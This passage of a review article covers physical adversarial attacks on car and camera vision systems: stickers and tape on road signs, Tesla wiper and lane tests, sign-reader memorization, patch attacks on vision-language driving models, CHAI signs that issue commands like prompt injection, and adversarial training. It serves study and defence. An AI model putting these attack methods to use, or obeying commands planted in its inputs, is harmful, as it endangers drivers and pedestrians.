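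Another attack, *ShapeShifter* (2018), fooled Faster R-CNN directly with stop signs whose patterns were far more obvious. *ShapeShifter* concedes in its discussion that a person would probably notice the pattern, but would still read the sign correctly. By mid-2018, researchers had shown that a physical sign could fool a detector, which Lu and colleagues had doubted, but nobody in this exchange had fooled a car.

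*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether an attacker would bother with stickers. Putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes far less skill than computing stickers. Wind also blows signs over, and some junctions lack the signs they should have, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway. Unlike a bag, though, stickers leave the sign readable to human drivers, who may have no reason to report it. Evtimov and colleagues thought most people would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism, but did not test this.

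## Tests on Tesla cars in 2019 and 2020

The researchers who made the 2018 stop-sign stickers never tested them on a Tesla. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, list six attacks that use stickers or posters to hide or fake road signs. The entry for RP2, the stop-sign method, is "None" under "commercial system testing". The first commercial tests listed are from 2022, on an unidentified vehicle model, and 2024, on a Tesla. Morris (2017), in the Fortune article *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, quoted the team's own FAQ: "this attack would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars."

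Two other groups did test Teslas, in different ways. In Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent reported that a picture on a screen had started a car's wipers and that stickers on the road had misled its steering. The security company McAfee altered a speed limit sign, as it reported in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.)

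| | Stop-sign stickers | Wiper and lane tests | Speed-limit tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | July 2017, published 2018 | March 2019 | February 2020 |
| What the team altered | A stop sign | A picture on a TV, and the road surface | A 35 mph sign |
| What read it | Two small classifiers the team had trained | Tesla's own networks in a Model S | A Mobileye camera in a 2016 Model S and Model X |
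| Misreading | "Stop" as a speed limit | Dry windshield as wet, stickers as a lane line | 35 as 85 |
| Effect on a car | None | Wipers started, car headed for the oncoming lane | Cruise control accelerated |

### How the three became one story

From the start, some reports said that the stickers fooled cars. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* says that the graffiti stickers fooled "the vehicles two-thirds of the time". The team had run a classifier on photographs of the sign and had not tested any vehicle. An undated blog post, Data Science Central's *Robust Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, claims that the sign fooled typical AI software, "such as built into a Tesla S".

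Reporters covering the real Tesla tests mentioned the stop sign again. In its 2019 story on the Tencent work, MIT Technology Review recalled that Dawn Song, one of the stop-sign researchers, had used stickers "to trick a self-driving car". A year later, the magazine's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* repeated this and described the Tencent test on Tesla in the next sentence. BGR's *Watch hackers manipulate a Tesla on Autopilot into accelerating to 85 MPH* (2020) quoted both sentences as earlier cases in which researchers were able "to fool a Tesla in Autopilot mode", which was true only of the Tencent test. ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* went further and reported that the stickers had set a stationary car in motion.

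A Chinese video blurb, *停车路牌贴胶带，AI误认限速标志加速冲过* (十八子金名, 2026), still merges the two experiments. It describes an AI that mistakes a stop sign with strips of tape on it for a speed limit sign and accelerates straight through. The stop sign comes from the 2018 experiment, and the tape and the acceleration come from the 2020 one.

McAfee's team began by replicating the stop-sign work in its lab, which is the only link between that work and the Tesla tests. Some reporters described the earlier stickers wrongly, but Beene (2020) did not. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, his Bloomberg article on the McAfee test, says the stickers fooled "a computer vision system".

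### Starting the wipers with a picture

The Tencent team tested a Model S 75 running software version 2018.6.1. The car detected rain with a wide-angle camera and a small neural network that produced a rain score between 0 and 1, whereas many cars use an optical sensor behind the windshield.

The researchers had broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so they could feed the network their own images and read the score. They couldn't compute gradients directly, because parts of the network were in a compiled form that they treated as a black box. They tried estimating gradients from queries and training a substitute model, but each query took at least a second. The camera images have 1,280 by 960 pixels, so estimating a single gradient one pixel at a time would have taken two weeks.

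The researchers turned to particle swarm optimization, which needs no gradient. They started with 50 random noise patterns and scored each one. Each pattern then moved towards a mixture of its own best version so far and the best version of any pattern in the swarm. After several rounds, the rain score for one image had risen from 0.0113 to 0.8204, though the researchers could hardly see a difference between the original and altered images. When they loaded the altered image into the car, the wipers started working very fast.

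An attacker outside the car can't edit the camera's pixels, so the researchers first confined the noise to a patch. This lowered the score but kept it above the threshold, but they found the patch's shape and brightness too hard to reproduce in the real world. They then put a screen in front of the car and used an optimizer to choose the images, with the car's response as the score. Random black and white dots barely raised the score, perhaps because the camera couldn't resolve them. Worley noise, a computer-graphics texture that resembles stone, water or cells, worked as well as sprinkling water on the windshield.

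This attack is more complete than the stop-sign experiment in one respect, because a commercial product misread a real scene and acted on it. But Tencent Keen Security Lab doesn't report a success rate or a range of distances or lighting. It is also somewhat unclear what fooled the network, because the pattern looks like water and may simply share features the network had learned to associate with rain.

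### Hiding a lane line and inventing one

Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, used camera images to find lane lines. The researchers tried to hide a line from the system by altering only the line and the area around it. Heavy digital noise removed the left line from the network's output, while lighter noise had almost no effect. They then placed patches around a real line, and the left line disappeared from the car's display.

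The researchers judged even the smallest patches that worked "too conspicuous" to escape a driver's notice. They concluded that the lane detector was robust to this kind of attack, and guessed that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

A detector that accepts broken lines might also accept a few marks that don't form a line. The researchers added three small squares to a camera image, and the network detected a lane with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the road at an intersection and approached with Autosteer on. The system treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right, so the car steered left. Halfway across, the system identified the left line of the car's own lane as the right line, and the car headed into the lane for oncoming traffic.

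The stickers seem to have needed no optimization, and the white paper describes none. It also doesn't report how many times the researchers ran the test or how often it worked. The researchers blamed the car's decision-making as well as its vision, because a car that detects that a lane leads into oncoming traffic should ignore that lane, however convincing the markings look.

### What needed access to the car's computer

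In their third demonstration, the researchers steered the Model S with a wireless gamepad. This required root access (full administrator control) to the Autopilot computer, which let them send false steering commands over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. They could steer without limits when the car was parked or travelling fast under cruise control, and at up to about 8 km/h just after the driver shifted from reverse to drive. This was an ordinary computer intrusion rather than an adversarial example, because it did not rely on misread camera images.

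The researchers stress that an attacker doesn't need root access to the target car for the wiper and lane-sticker attacks. But they used root access to develop the attacks, inserting test images and reading the networks' outputs, and a driver can't see the rain score that guided their search. An attacker would probably need a similar car to experiment on first, at least for the wipers. The road stickers would be easier to copy. The published script for gaining root access worked on software version 2018.6.1, and Tesla fixed that vulnerability in version 2018.24.

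Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies with its summary of the research. Tesla objected that the wiper test used a TV placed directly in front of the windshield, a situation drivers would not meet on the road, and that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta and customers could switch to manual. In response to the sticker test, Tesla argued that a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and "should be prepared to do so at all times". Tesla also said it had fixed the main weakness behind the gamepad demonstration in 2017 and 2018, before the team reported it, and knew of no customer affected by any of this research.

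Tesla's objection about the wipers is fair for the test itself, although the researchers pointed out that many Chinese taxis carry advertising screens in their rear windows. In its reply about the stickers, Tesla did not dispute that the car misread the road. It placed the responsibility on the driver, who would have to notice the error partway through an intersection.

### From four stickers to one strip of tape

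McAfee's researchers spent 18 months on their project. They first built a webcam-based classifier for road signs and made stickers that caused it to read a stop sign as "added lane". They also covered parts of signs and put stickers in random places, and the classifier still read the signs correctly. This is a useful check because the earlier stop-sign researchers had not compared their stickers with arbitrary ones, but McAfee gives no counts for it.

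Cars at the time didn't brake for stop signs on their own, so the team switched to speed limit signs. In the lab, computed stickers made a 35 mph sign read as 45, and one set also fooled the standard networks Inception-v3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

The team then tested stickered signs on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both used Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system, which reads speed limits and displays them to the driver. The camera read the 35 as 85 almost immediately, and did so repeatedly. The researchers removed stickers to find when the attack would fail, but the camera kept misreading the sign. They eventually reduced the attack to one piece of black electrical tape, about 2 inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3, and the camera's top prediction was still 85.

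The results don't show very clearly that attacks computed on open models transfer to a closed one, which is what McAfee presents this as testing. The lab examples were meant to be read as 45, but the camera read 85, so it was not just repeating the classifier's error. A plain strip of tape then had the same effect as four computed stickers. It seems more likely that the stickers worked on the EyeQ3 because they made the 3 look like an 8, and that the optimization contributed little beyond their placement.

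The remaining question was whether the misreading could change the car's speed. Tesla's cruise control had a feature that let the driver set the speed to the limit the car had detected, by double-tapping a lever. A McAfee researcher, Mark Bereza, owned a Tesla with this feature. The altered sign made it display 85, and after the double tap the car began to accelerate. The driver braked well before it reached that speed. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, notes that the car in the video was rolling slowly when the driver switched on cruise control, and that the test stopped at 50 mph. Headlines about a car speeding up to 85, or by 50 mph, describe what the misread sign told the cruise control to do. (The difference between the two limits is 50 mph.)

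### How far the result extends

The acceleration apparently happened only with the first version of this cruise control feature, and only when the driver double-tapped the lever. A car would not have sped up just by passing the sign. Stumpf points out that cruise control also slowed for vehicles ahead, so the tape could not have made the car drive into stopped traffic.

The EyeQ3 camera was old by 2020, as Tesla had fitted it from September 2014 to October 2016. Stumpf estimates that around 50,000 vulnerable Teslas were on the road. Audi, Mazda, Nissan and other carmakers used the same chip, and he puts the worldwide total at up to 5.7 million vehicles. He found no sign that anyone had tried the tape on those brands, whose cars may respond differently to a detected speed limit.

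McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera. The tape didn't fool it, but the team described its testing as "very limited". Newer Teslas did not use the EyeQ3 and, in early 2020, did not appear to read road signs at all. Wang and colleagues have since found evidence that cars from Tesla and at least 12 of the other 14 best-selling US brands of 2023 use cameras to read signs.

McAfee told Tesla about the problem on September 27, 2019 and Mobileye on October 3. Both companies expressed interest, but neither planned to fix the existing cameras. Tesla didn't answer questions from Bloomberg or MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review reports that Tesla had acknowledged the findings and would not fix that generation of hardware.

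A Mobileye spokesperson responded that the system was there to support human drivers, and that autonomous vehicles would supplement cameras with other data, such as crowdsourced maps. Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of threat research, told Beene it was "quite improbable" that anyone would see this attack in the wild before cars became truly autonomous. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, was more worried. She pointed out that an attacker who can alter the surroundings doesn't need to break into the car, and she wanted regulators to give autonomous cars a vision test.

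### An adversarial example or a forged sign?

A Mobileye spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company didn't count the altered sign as an adversarial attack, because such stickers could fool a person too. That is a reasonable reading of the usual definition for images, which requires a person to read the altered object correctly. Somebody altered the sign on purpose and the camera misread it, so whether it counts as an adversarial attack depends on how people would read it.

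McAfee reports that many people who saw the taped sign didn't realize anyone had altered it. Gizmodo took this as a reply to Mobileye, at least for the tape. But McAfee doesn't report which number people saw. They may have seen an ordinary 35, which would make the sign an adversarial example, or an ordinary 85, which would make it a good forgery.

A simple experiment could settle this. Elsayed and colleagues showed people perturbed pictures for a fraction of a second, and researchers could do the same with photographs of the sign, with and without the tape, at the size a driver would see from a moving car. Neither company cites such a test.

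The shape of the digits gives Mobileye's view some support. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the gaps on its left side, which people also use to tell the two digits apart, and tape that lengthens the middle bar fills part of that space. Ilyas and colleagues would probably call the shape of a digit a robust feature, so a classifier that ignored every faint pattern in the image could still misread this sign. But most people with time to look would presumably see a 3 with tape on it and question an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road.

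An adversarial example can be as simple as a piece of tape. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes attacks with one or two plain black or white stickers on LISA-CNN, one of the two classifiers from the stop-sign experiment. The researchers placed the stickers digitally on Street View images of real signs and searched for the most effective positions. The classifier gave wrong labels with up to 90% confidence, and some positions worked on every sign tested. These are much clearer cases than the taped 3, because a blank rectangle doesn't make a stop sign look like a different sign to a person.

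Tencent Keen Security Lab defines adversarial examples as inputs that can make a neural network give an incorrect output. That definition covers the tape, but it also covers any photograph a model gets wrong. The team's physical attacks would also meet a narrower definition, which requires that a person wouldn't make the same mistake. A driver wouldn't mistake a TV seen through a dry windshield for rain, or a few small squares on the road for a lane line.

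A better classifier could in principle read the taped sign as 35 if people still do, but if the tape really turns the 3 into something like an 8, the car needs information from somewhere other than the sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out that someone attacking a road sign can use scratches, stickers or any other defacement, and has no reason to keep the change small. An attacker could also put up a fake 85 mph sign. Even a perfectly robust classifier would read that sign as 85, and the car could only determine that it should ignore the sign by checking a map or the surrounding road.

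## Tests on commercial sign readers and other deployed cameras

The Tencent and McAfee teams demonstrated attacks that misled particular Teslas, but they tested only a few cars. Wang and colleagues measured how often published attacks work on the sign readers in ordinary new cars. They tested only hiding attacks, which hide a real sign, but their analysis also covers appearing attacks, which fake one.

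### Three attacks on four cars

The four cars were 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The paper keeps them anonymous and calls them C1 to C4. C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limits, and C2 reads both, so there are five combinations of car and sign type.

Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests. These were the 2018 version of RP2 for detectors, SIB from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019), and FTE from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which had also fooled one unidentified commercial car. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the published ones, or better, on the models each attack was designed for. The cars'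 software is closed, so the researchers computed each pattern on two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars.

That gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun. No map listed these temporary signs, so the cars had to rely on their cameras. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before reaching it or a speed limit sign on passing it. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

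| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Computed on | C2, stop sign | The other four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| RP2 | 18.9% | Faster R-CNN | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | 46.1% | YOLOv5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | 46.1% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | 89.8% | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | 89.8% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |

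Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The laboratory rates also didn't predict which attack would do best. FTE had the highest transfer rate but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest and succeeded against C2 three times out of three. Neither successful attack worked on C2's reading of speed limits. Wang and colleagues suggest that C2's maker may have tuned its stop-sign reader to avoid false alarms, or may still use an older model, but they can't check either explanation from outside. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

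Three runs per combination is very few. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight, so some of the attacks that scored zero may work occasionally. The overall pattern of 84 failures in 90 runs is much firmer.

Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. This looks too high. The team tested four models, but the paper lists five candidates to protect the makers, and the estimate counts every car that all five brands sold. It also assumes that all of a brand's models read signs in the same way.

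### One glimpse of the sign is enough

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars store a sign once they have detected it. With a car standing still, they showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did. C2 kept a stop sign on its display until it had passed the spot, and C2, C3 and C4 all displayed a speed limit as they passed.

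Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one video frame to the next, typically drops an object within three seconds of losing it. Wang and colleagues call the cars' behaviour spatial memorization because a car remembers a sign until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes.

A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If fᵢ is the chance that the attack works at moment i, and the moments are independent, the chances for the whole approach are:

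hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Suppose the approach contains 20 such moments. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment works at all 20 only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. An appearing attack has to work only once, so even if it works just 10% of the time at each moment, it succeeds overall 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of the time.

A faster car has fewer chances to read the sign. The shortest display the researchers tried was one second, which was long enough for C2, C3 and C4 to store the sign. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 at 30 mph. If each second is a separate chance to read the sign, the hiding attack that works 90% of the time would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about two-thirds of the time at 30 mph. The slow drives on the roof were therefore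 probably harder for the attacker than a normal road would be.

The moments aren't independent, since two views a second apart look much alike. If all 20 succeeded or failed together, hiding attacks would work 90% of the time and appearing attacks 10%. Real attacks presumably fall between these two cases, depending heavily on whether they reliably fail at some distance. Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks and tested them on the open models they were designed for, at distances up to 30 metres. They then estimated the overall success rate with memorization, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

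| Attack | Frames in which it worked, at its weakest distance | Frames in which it worked, all distances | Estimated success with memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 prevented detection of the sign in every frame taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but that is little use to an attacker if the car detects and stores the sign at 8 metres.

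SIB also has an appearing version. On the model SIB was designed for, the hiding version looks about three times as effective as the appearing version when results are averaged over frames, as is usual. Accounting for memorization reverses the order, with estimates of 87.6% for appearing and 45.1% for hiding. On six other detectors, the estimates are 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

Memorization only partly explains why the cars resisted the attacks. The three hiding attacks worked in 39.1% of frames on those six detectors, and accounting for memorization lowers the estimate to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% from the cars. Averages over frames clearly exaggerate what a hiding attack can do to a car that stores signs. But C1 doesn't store signs, and it still resisted all six patterns in all 18 runs. C2 does store them, yet two patterns worked on it, so they must have kept the stop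 sign hidden whenever C2 could otherwise have stored it. The differences between cars must come largely from something else, most likely the detectors themselves.

### Altered speed limits on a test track

An earlier test on a commercial sign reader had gone much better for the attackers. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. They worked at Harman, a car electronics maker, but had no access to the workings of the car's sign reader. About 40% of the signs they printed fooled it as they drove around a track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, and those signs worked on almost every lap.

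The printed signs came from about 1,500 that Morgulis and colleagues had computed to fool their own classifiers. The team displayed these on a television in front of a camera connected to a different classifier, kept about 100 that fooled this classifier from more than 90% of the viewing positions, and chose by hand which of those to print. If all the rejected signs would have failed on the car, fewer than 3% of the 1,500 would have worked. The team had first guessed that under 5% would work.

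The two studies also count success differently. Morgulis and colleagues counted a test as a failure if the car ignored the sign, which is the goal of a hiding attack, but as a success if the sign made the reader freeze for about a minute, which they hadn't expected and couldn't explain.

An attack that changes one speed limit into another neither hides a sign nor makes one appear, so neither formula applies directly. Wang and colleagues point out that the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the car shows the limit it read when closest to the sign. Otherwise it shows the limit it read from farthest away. In both cases the attack has to work at one moment instead of 20, so a 90% success rate at that moment is also 90% overall. This would make speed limits much easier to alter than to hide, but nobody in either study tested how the cars handle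 conflicting readings.

### Pictures that a car reads as signs

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, present DiffSign, an appearing attack that uses a text-to-image model. The optimization steers the model towards a picture that a detector identifies as a sign, and away from the words and digits that would let a person recognize it as a sign. The results look something like a logo or street art, and some include pandas.

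Ma and colleagues drove two cars from leading brands past the printed pictures, ten times for each scenario, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side. The pictures were meant to make one car read a 5 km/h limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The false sign appeared on the car's screen in 97% of runs. The researchers moved the car away after each run to make sure its memory had cleared. They didn't try a fake stop sign, because one of the cars can't read stop signs, and they didn't report whether the cars slowed down.

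In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so a driver might well notice it even without taking it for a sign.

Memorization probably explains part of the gap between 97% and 6.67%, since DiffSign needed only one detection per drive and the hiding attacks needed an unbroken run of misses. But DiffSign also transfers unusually well. In digital tests with fake stop signs, eight detectors reported a sign in 82.7% of single images on average. If the cars' detectors were as easy to fool, two independent chances to detect the sign would be enough for 97%, so DiffSign's success would hardly have depended on memorization.

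SIB's appearing attack would be a better test of memorization, because it averaged only 17.0% on the same eight detectors. Even at that rate, it would succeed at least once in 20 independent moments about 98% of the time. Ma and colleagues report no car test of SIB, and Wang and colleagues tried only its hiding version. The two teams also used different cars and different signs. Running a hiding and an appearing attack on the same car would show how much memorization matters.

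Even if a system remembers a sign after a single detection, that detection has to come early enough to affect the driving. Ma and colleagues also tested fake stop signs in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for DiffSign in all ten runs and never for SIB. They explain that the detector recognized SIB's pattern only at short range, too late for the car to react.

### Driving models that answer in words

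Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which gives driving advice in words. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial patches on three of these systems: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. All three are openly available research models, and they were tested only in a simulator.

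In one scenario, a pedestrian was crossing the road, and the patch on a nearby bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the patch on a highway billboard was meant to make the model recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier. Across both scenarios, the models gave the dangerous recommendation in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack.

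The errors also persisted, with the longest run averaging 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames sampled half a second apart, or roughly three to four seconds. Voting over recent frames doesn't help if nearly all of them are wrong, though Lu and colleagues had argued in 2017 that a car could outvote a few bad ones.

These models can fail to detect a hazard, as a sign reader does when it misses a stop sign, but they can also mention the hazard and still recommend turning towards it. With the patch on the bus shelter, Dolphins mostly missed the danger, mentioning a pedestrian in only 21.2% of frames, down from 92.3%. On the highway, OmniDrive mentioned the barrier in 58.3% of frames but recommended turning right in 75.6%. Since these add up to well over 100%, it must have mentioned the barrier and recommended turning towards it in at least a third of the frames.

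An attacker may not need to know which model a car uses. In the same group's study of transfer, Fernandez and colleagues found that crosswalk patches made for LeapVAD worked slightly more often on OmniDrive (72.1%) than on LeapVAD itself (71.7%). Combining the predictions of several models lowered the success rate, but only to around 60%. These figures come from five simulated drives per scenario. The comparison drives had no patch, so some of the effect might come from having any large, strange picture beside the road. The group did not print a patch or drive a real car past one, and results from commercial sign readers are a good reason not to assume that these rates would hold on real roads.

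### Signs that give orders

*CHAI* (2026), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", attacks vision-language models with legible text, whereas the patches in these simulations contain no message that a person could read. The researchers searched for wordings that a model would treat as an instruction and placed them on signs in the camera's view. They tested the signs on models for driving, landing a drone and tracking objects from the air, and also on a real robotic vehicle.

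*CHAI* relies entirely on wording, which makes it almost the opposite of DiffSign. When Ma and colleagues generated stop signs without the word STOP, only 19% of people still recognized a stop sign, but the detector did so in 82% of images, so the wording hardly mattered to it.

A sign of this kind is closer to prompt injection than to an adversarial example in the usual sense. In prompt injection, somebody hides commands for a language model in a document or web page that the model has to process. Here the model reads the sign correctly but makes the mistake of following it, whereas a person would probably wonder who had put the words there. No perturbation budget describes such an attack, and a model that resisted every small change to an image's pixels could still follow the instruction.

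### A car wrap and a license plate camera

Flock Safety's roadside cameras read license plates and also record each car's make, colour and other features. In August 2026, security professional Bill Swearingen presented a printed pattern meant to stop the software from recognizing a car at all. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with the pattern and driven it past a Flock camera. TechSpot quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops reported this as fact in its headline, *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026).

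The fuller account that followed in September described weaker results. According to Carscoops (2026), the camera still detected the Yaris when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view. Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only when its confidence that it has detected a vehicle is at least 75%. Its confidence for the Yaris without a wrap was over 90%.

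The evidence for even this limited success comes from the people who made the pattern and the video. In August, the Czech news site Centrum.cz noted in *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* that the public demonstration was one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. The project says it has tested patterns against eleven detection models but concedes that no single pattern fools all of them. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* adds that Swearingen has published few technical details.

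The accounts also include no test of a plain wrap covering the same bodywork and windows. A car without visible windows looks much less like a car, so plain vinyl might also have lowered the camera's confidence. Without that test, the Yaris is weak evidence that an adversarial pattern can defeat a Flock camera.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, study a less conspicuous attack that alters only a rim around the license plate. They targeted fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader, and designed the attack with full knowledge of the model. An attacker wouldn't have that knowledge of Flock's software.

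## How adversarial training works

Most of the attacks on road signs and cameras targeted models not known to have been trained to resist them. Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool. At each step, the training program perturbs the images to fool the classifier with its current weights, but keeps the correct labels. It then adjusts the weights so that the classifier does better on the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in 2014, but most later work builds on the version Mądry and colleagues published in 2017.

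### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues minimize the average loss after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the inner problem, in which the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation δ that most increases the loss L for this image, with the weights held fixed. The minimum outside is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. Statisticians have studied problems of this min-max form since Abraham Wald's work in 1939.

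Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats using two measurements, shape and texture. Shape averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, texture averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, and an attacker can shift each by up to 0.5. The score is shape + w × texture, with w at least zero. An average dog scores 1 + 0.1w, so ordinary training raises w. The inner maximum corresponds to the worst attack, under which the same dog scores 0.5 − 0.4w, so adversarial training lowers w to zero and the classifier ignores texture.

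To solve the outer problem, the defender finds the worst perturbation, holds it fixed and follows the ordinary gradient for the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies this for smooth functions, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but in the experiments the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

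If the loss on an image is low for every permitted perturbation, no attack within the budget can change its label. Training can't guarantee this, because PGD may fail to find the worst perturbation, and the loss may be low on training images but high on new ones.

### The training loop and its cost

On CIFAR-10, the usual budget is ε = 8/255 with PGD steps of 2/255. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps, while Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used 10. The loop is:

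1. Take a small batch of training images and their labels.
2. With the weights fixed, run 7 to 10 steps of PGD from a random start to raise the loss on each image.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and adjust the weights once to lower it.
4. Go on to the next batch. When an image comes up again, compute a new perturbation for it, because the weights have changed.

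Without the recomputation in step 4, the network could learn to handle one fixed set of adversarial examples and stay open to new ones.

Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one gradient per batch, and adversarial training with K steps of PGD needs K + 1, so 7 steps multiply the computation by 8 and 10 steps by 11. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report a similar slowdown in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Training a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes, or 6.9 times as long, with 7-step PGD. They add that only laboratories with large clusters had been able to run adversarial training on ImageNet, and that one of them used 128 GPUs.

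### What it achieved in 2017

Mądry and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same CIFAR-10 network design, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 45.8% |

This was a large gain, but the network still misclassified more than half the attacked images, and its accuracy on clean images had fallen by 7.9 points. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory".

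They did much better on MNIST digits, keeping 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack with a budget of 0.3. Digits are an unusually easy case, however, because they allow a shortcut that photographs don't. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training.

Adversarial training also worked better with larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest MNIST networks could learn the digits with ordinary training, but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples. A robust boundary has to leave room around every training image, which makes it more complicated than one that only separates the images.

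### Why training on single steps failed

FGSM needs only one extra gradient per batch, so attacking the training images with it would take much less computation than with PGD. Training with FGSM works at small budgets, because the loss is close to linear over short distances and FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD. At larger budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM had no resistance to PGD.

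Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network can get a low loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss can curve so sharply around each training image that the gradient there points in a useless direction and FGSM produces a weak perturbation. Training rewards both outcomes equally. The researchers compare the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what the designer wanted.

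"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" reports error rates for an Inception-v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step attacks. On ImageNet, the network's error rate was 26.6% against single-step perturbations computed on the network itself and 36.3% against those computed on Inception-v4, an undefended network. An attacker with the network's weights should do better than one without them, so the network's own gradient must have been misleading.

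One remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds training examples with perturbations computed on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained can't affect. It was meant to resist attacks transferred from other models, not attackers who have access to the network's weights. PGD reduces the problem by recomputing the gradient several times, but may not remove it. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that multi-step training can end in the same kind of false solution.

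### Free and fast training

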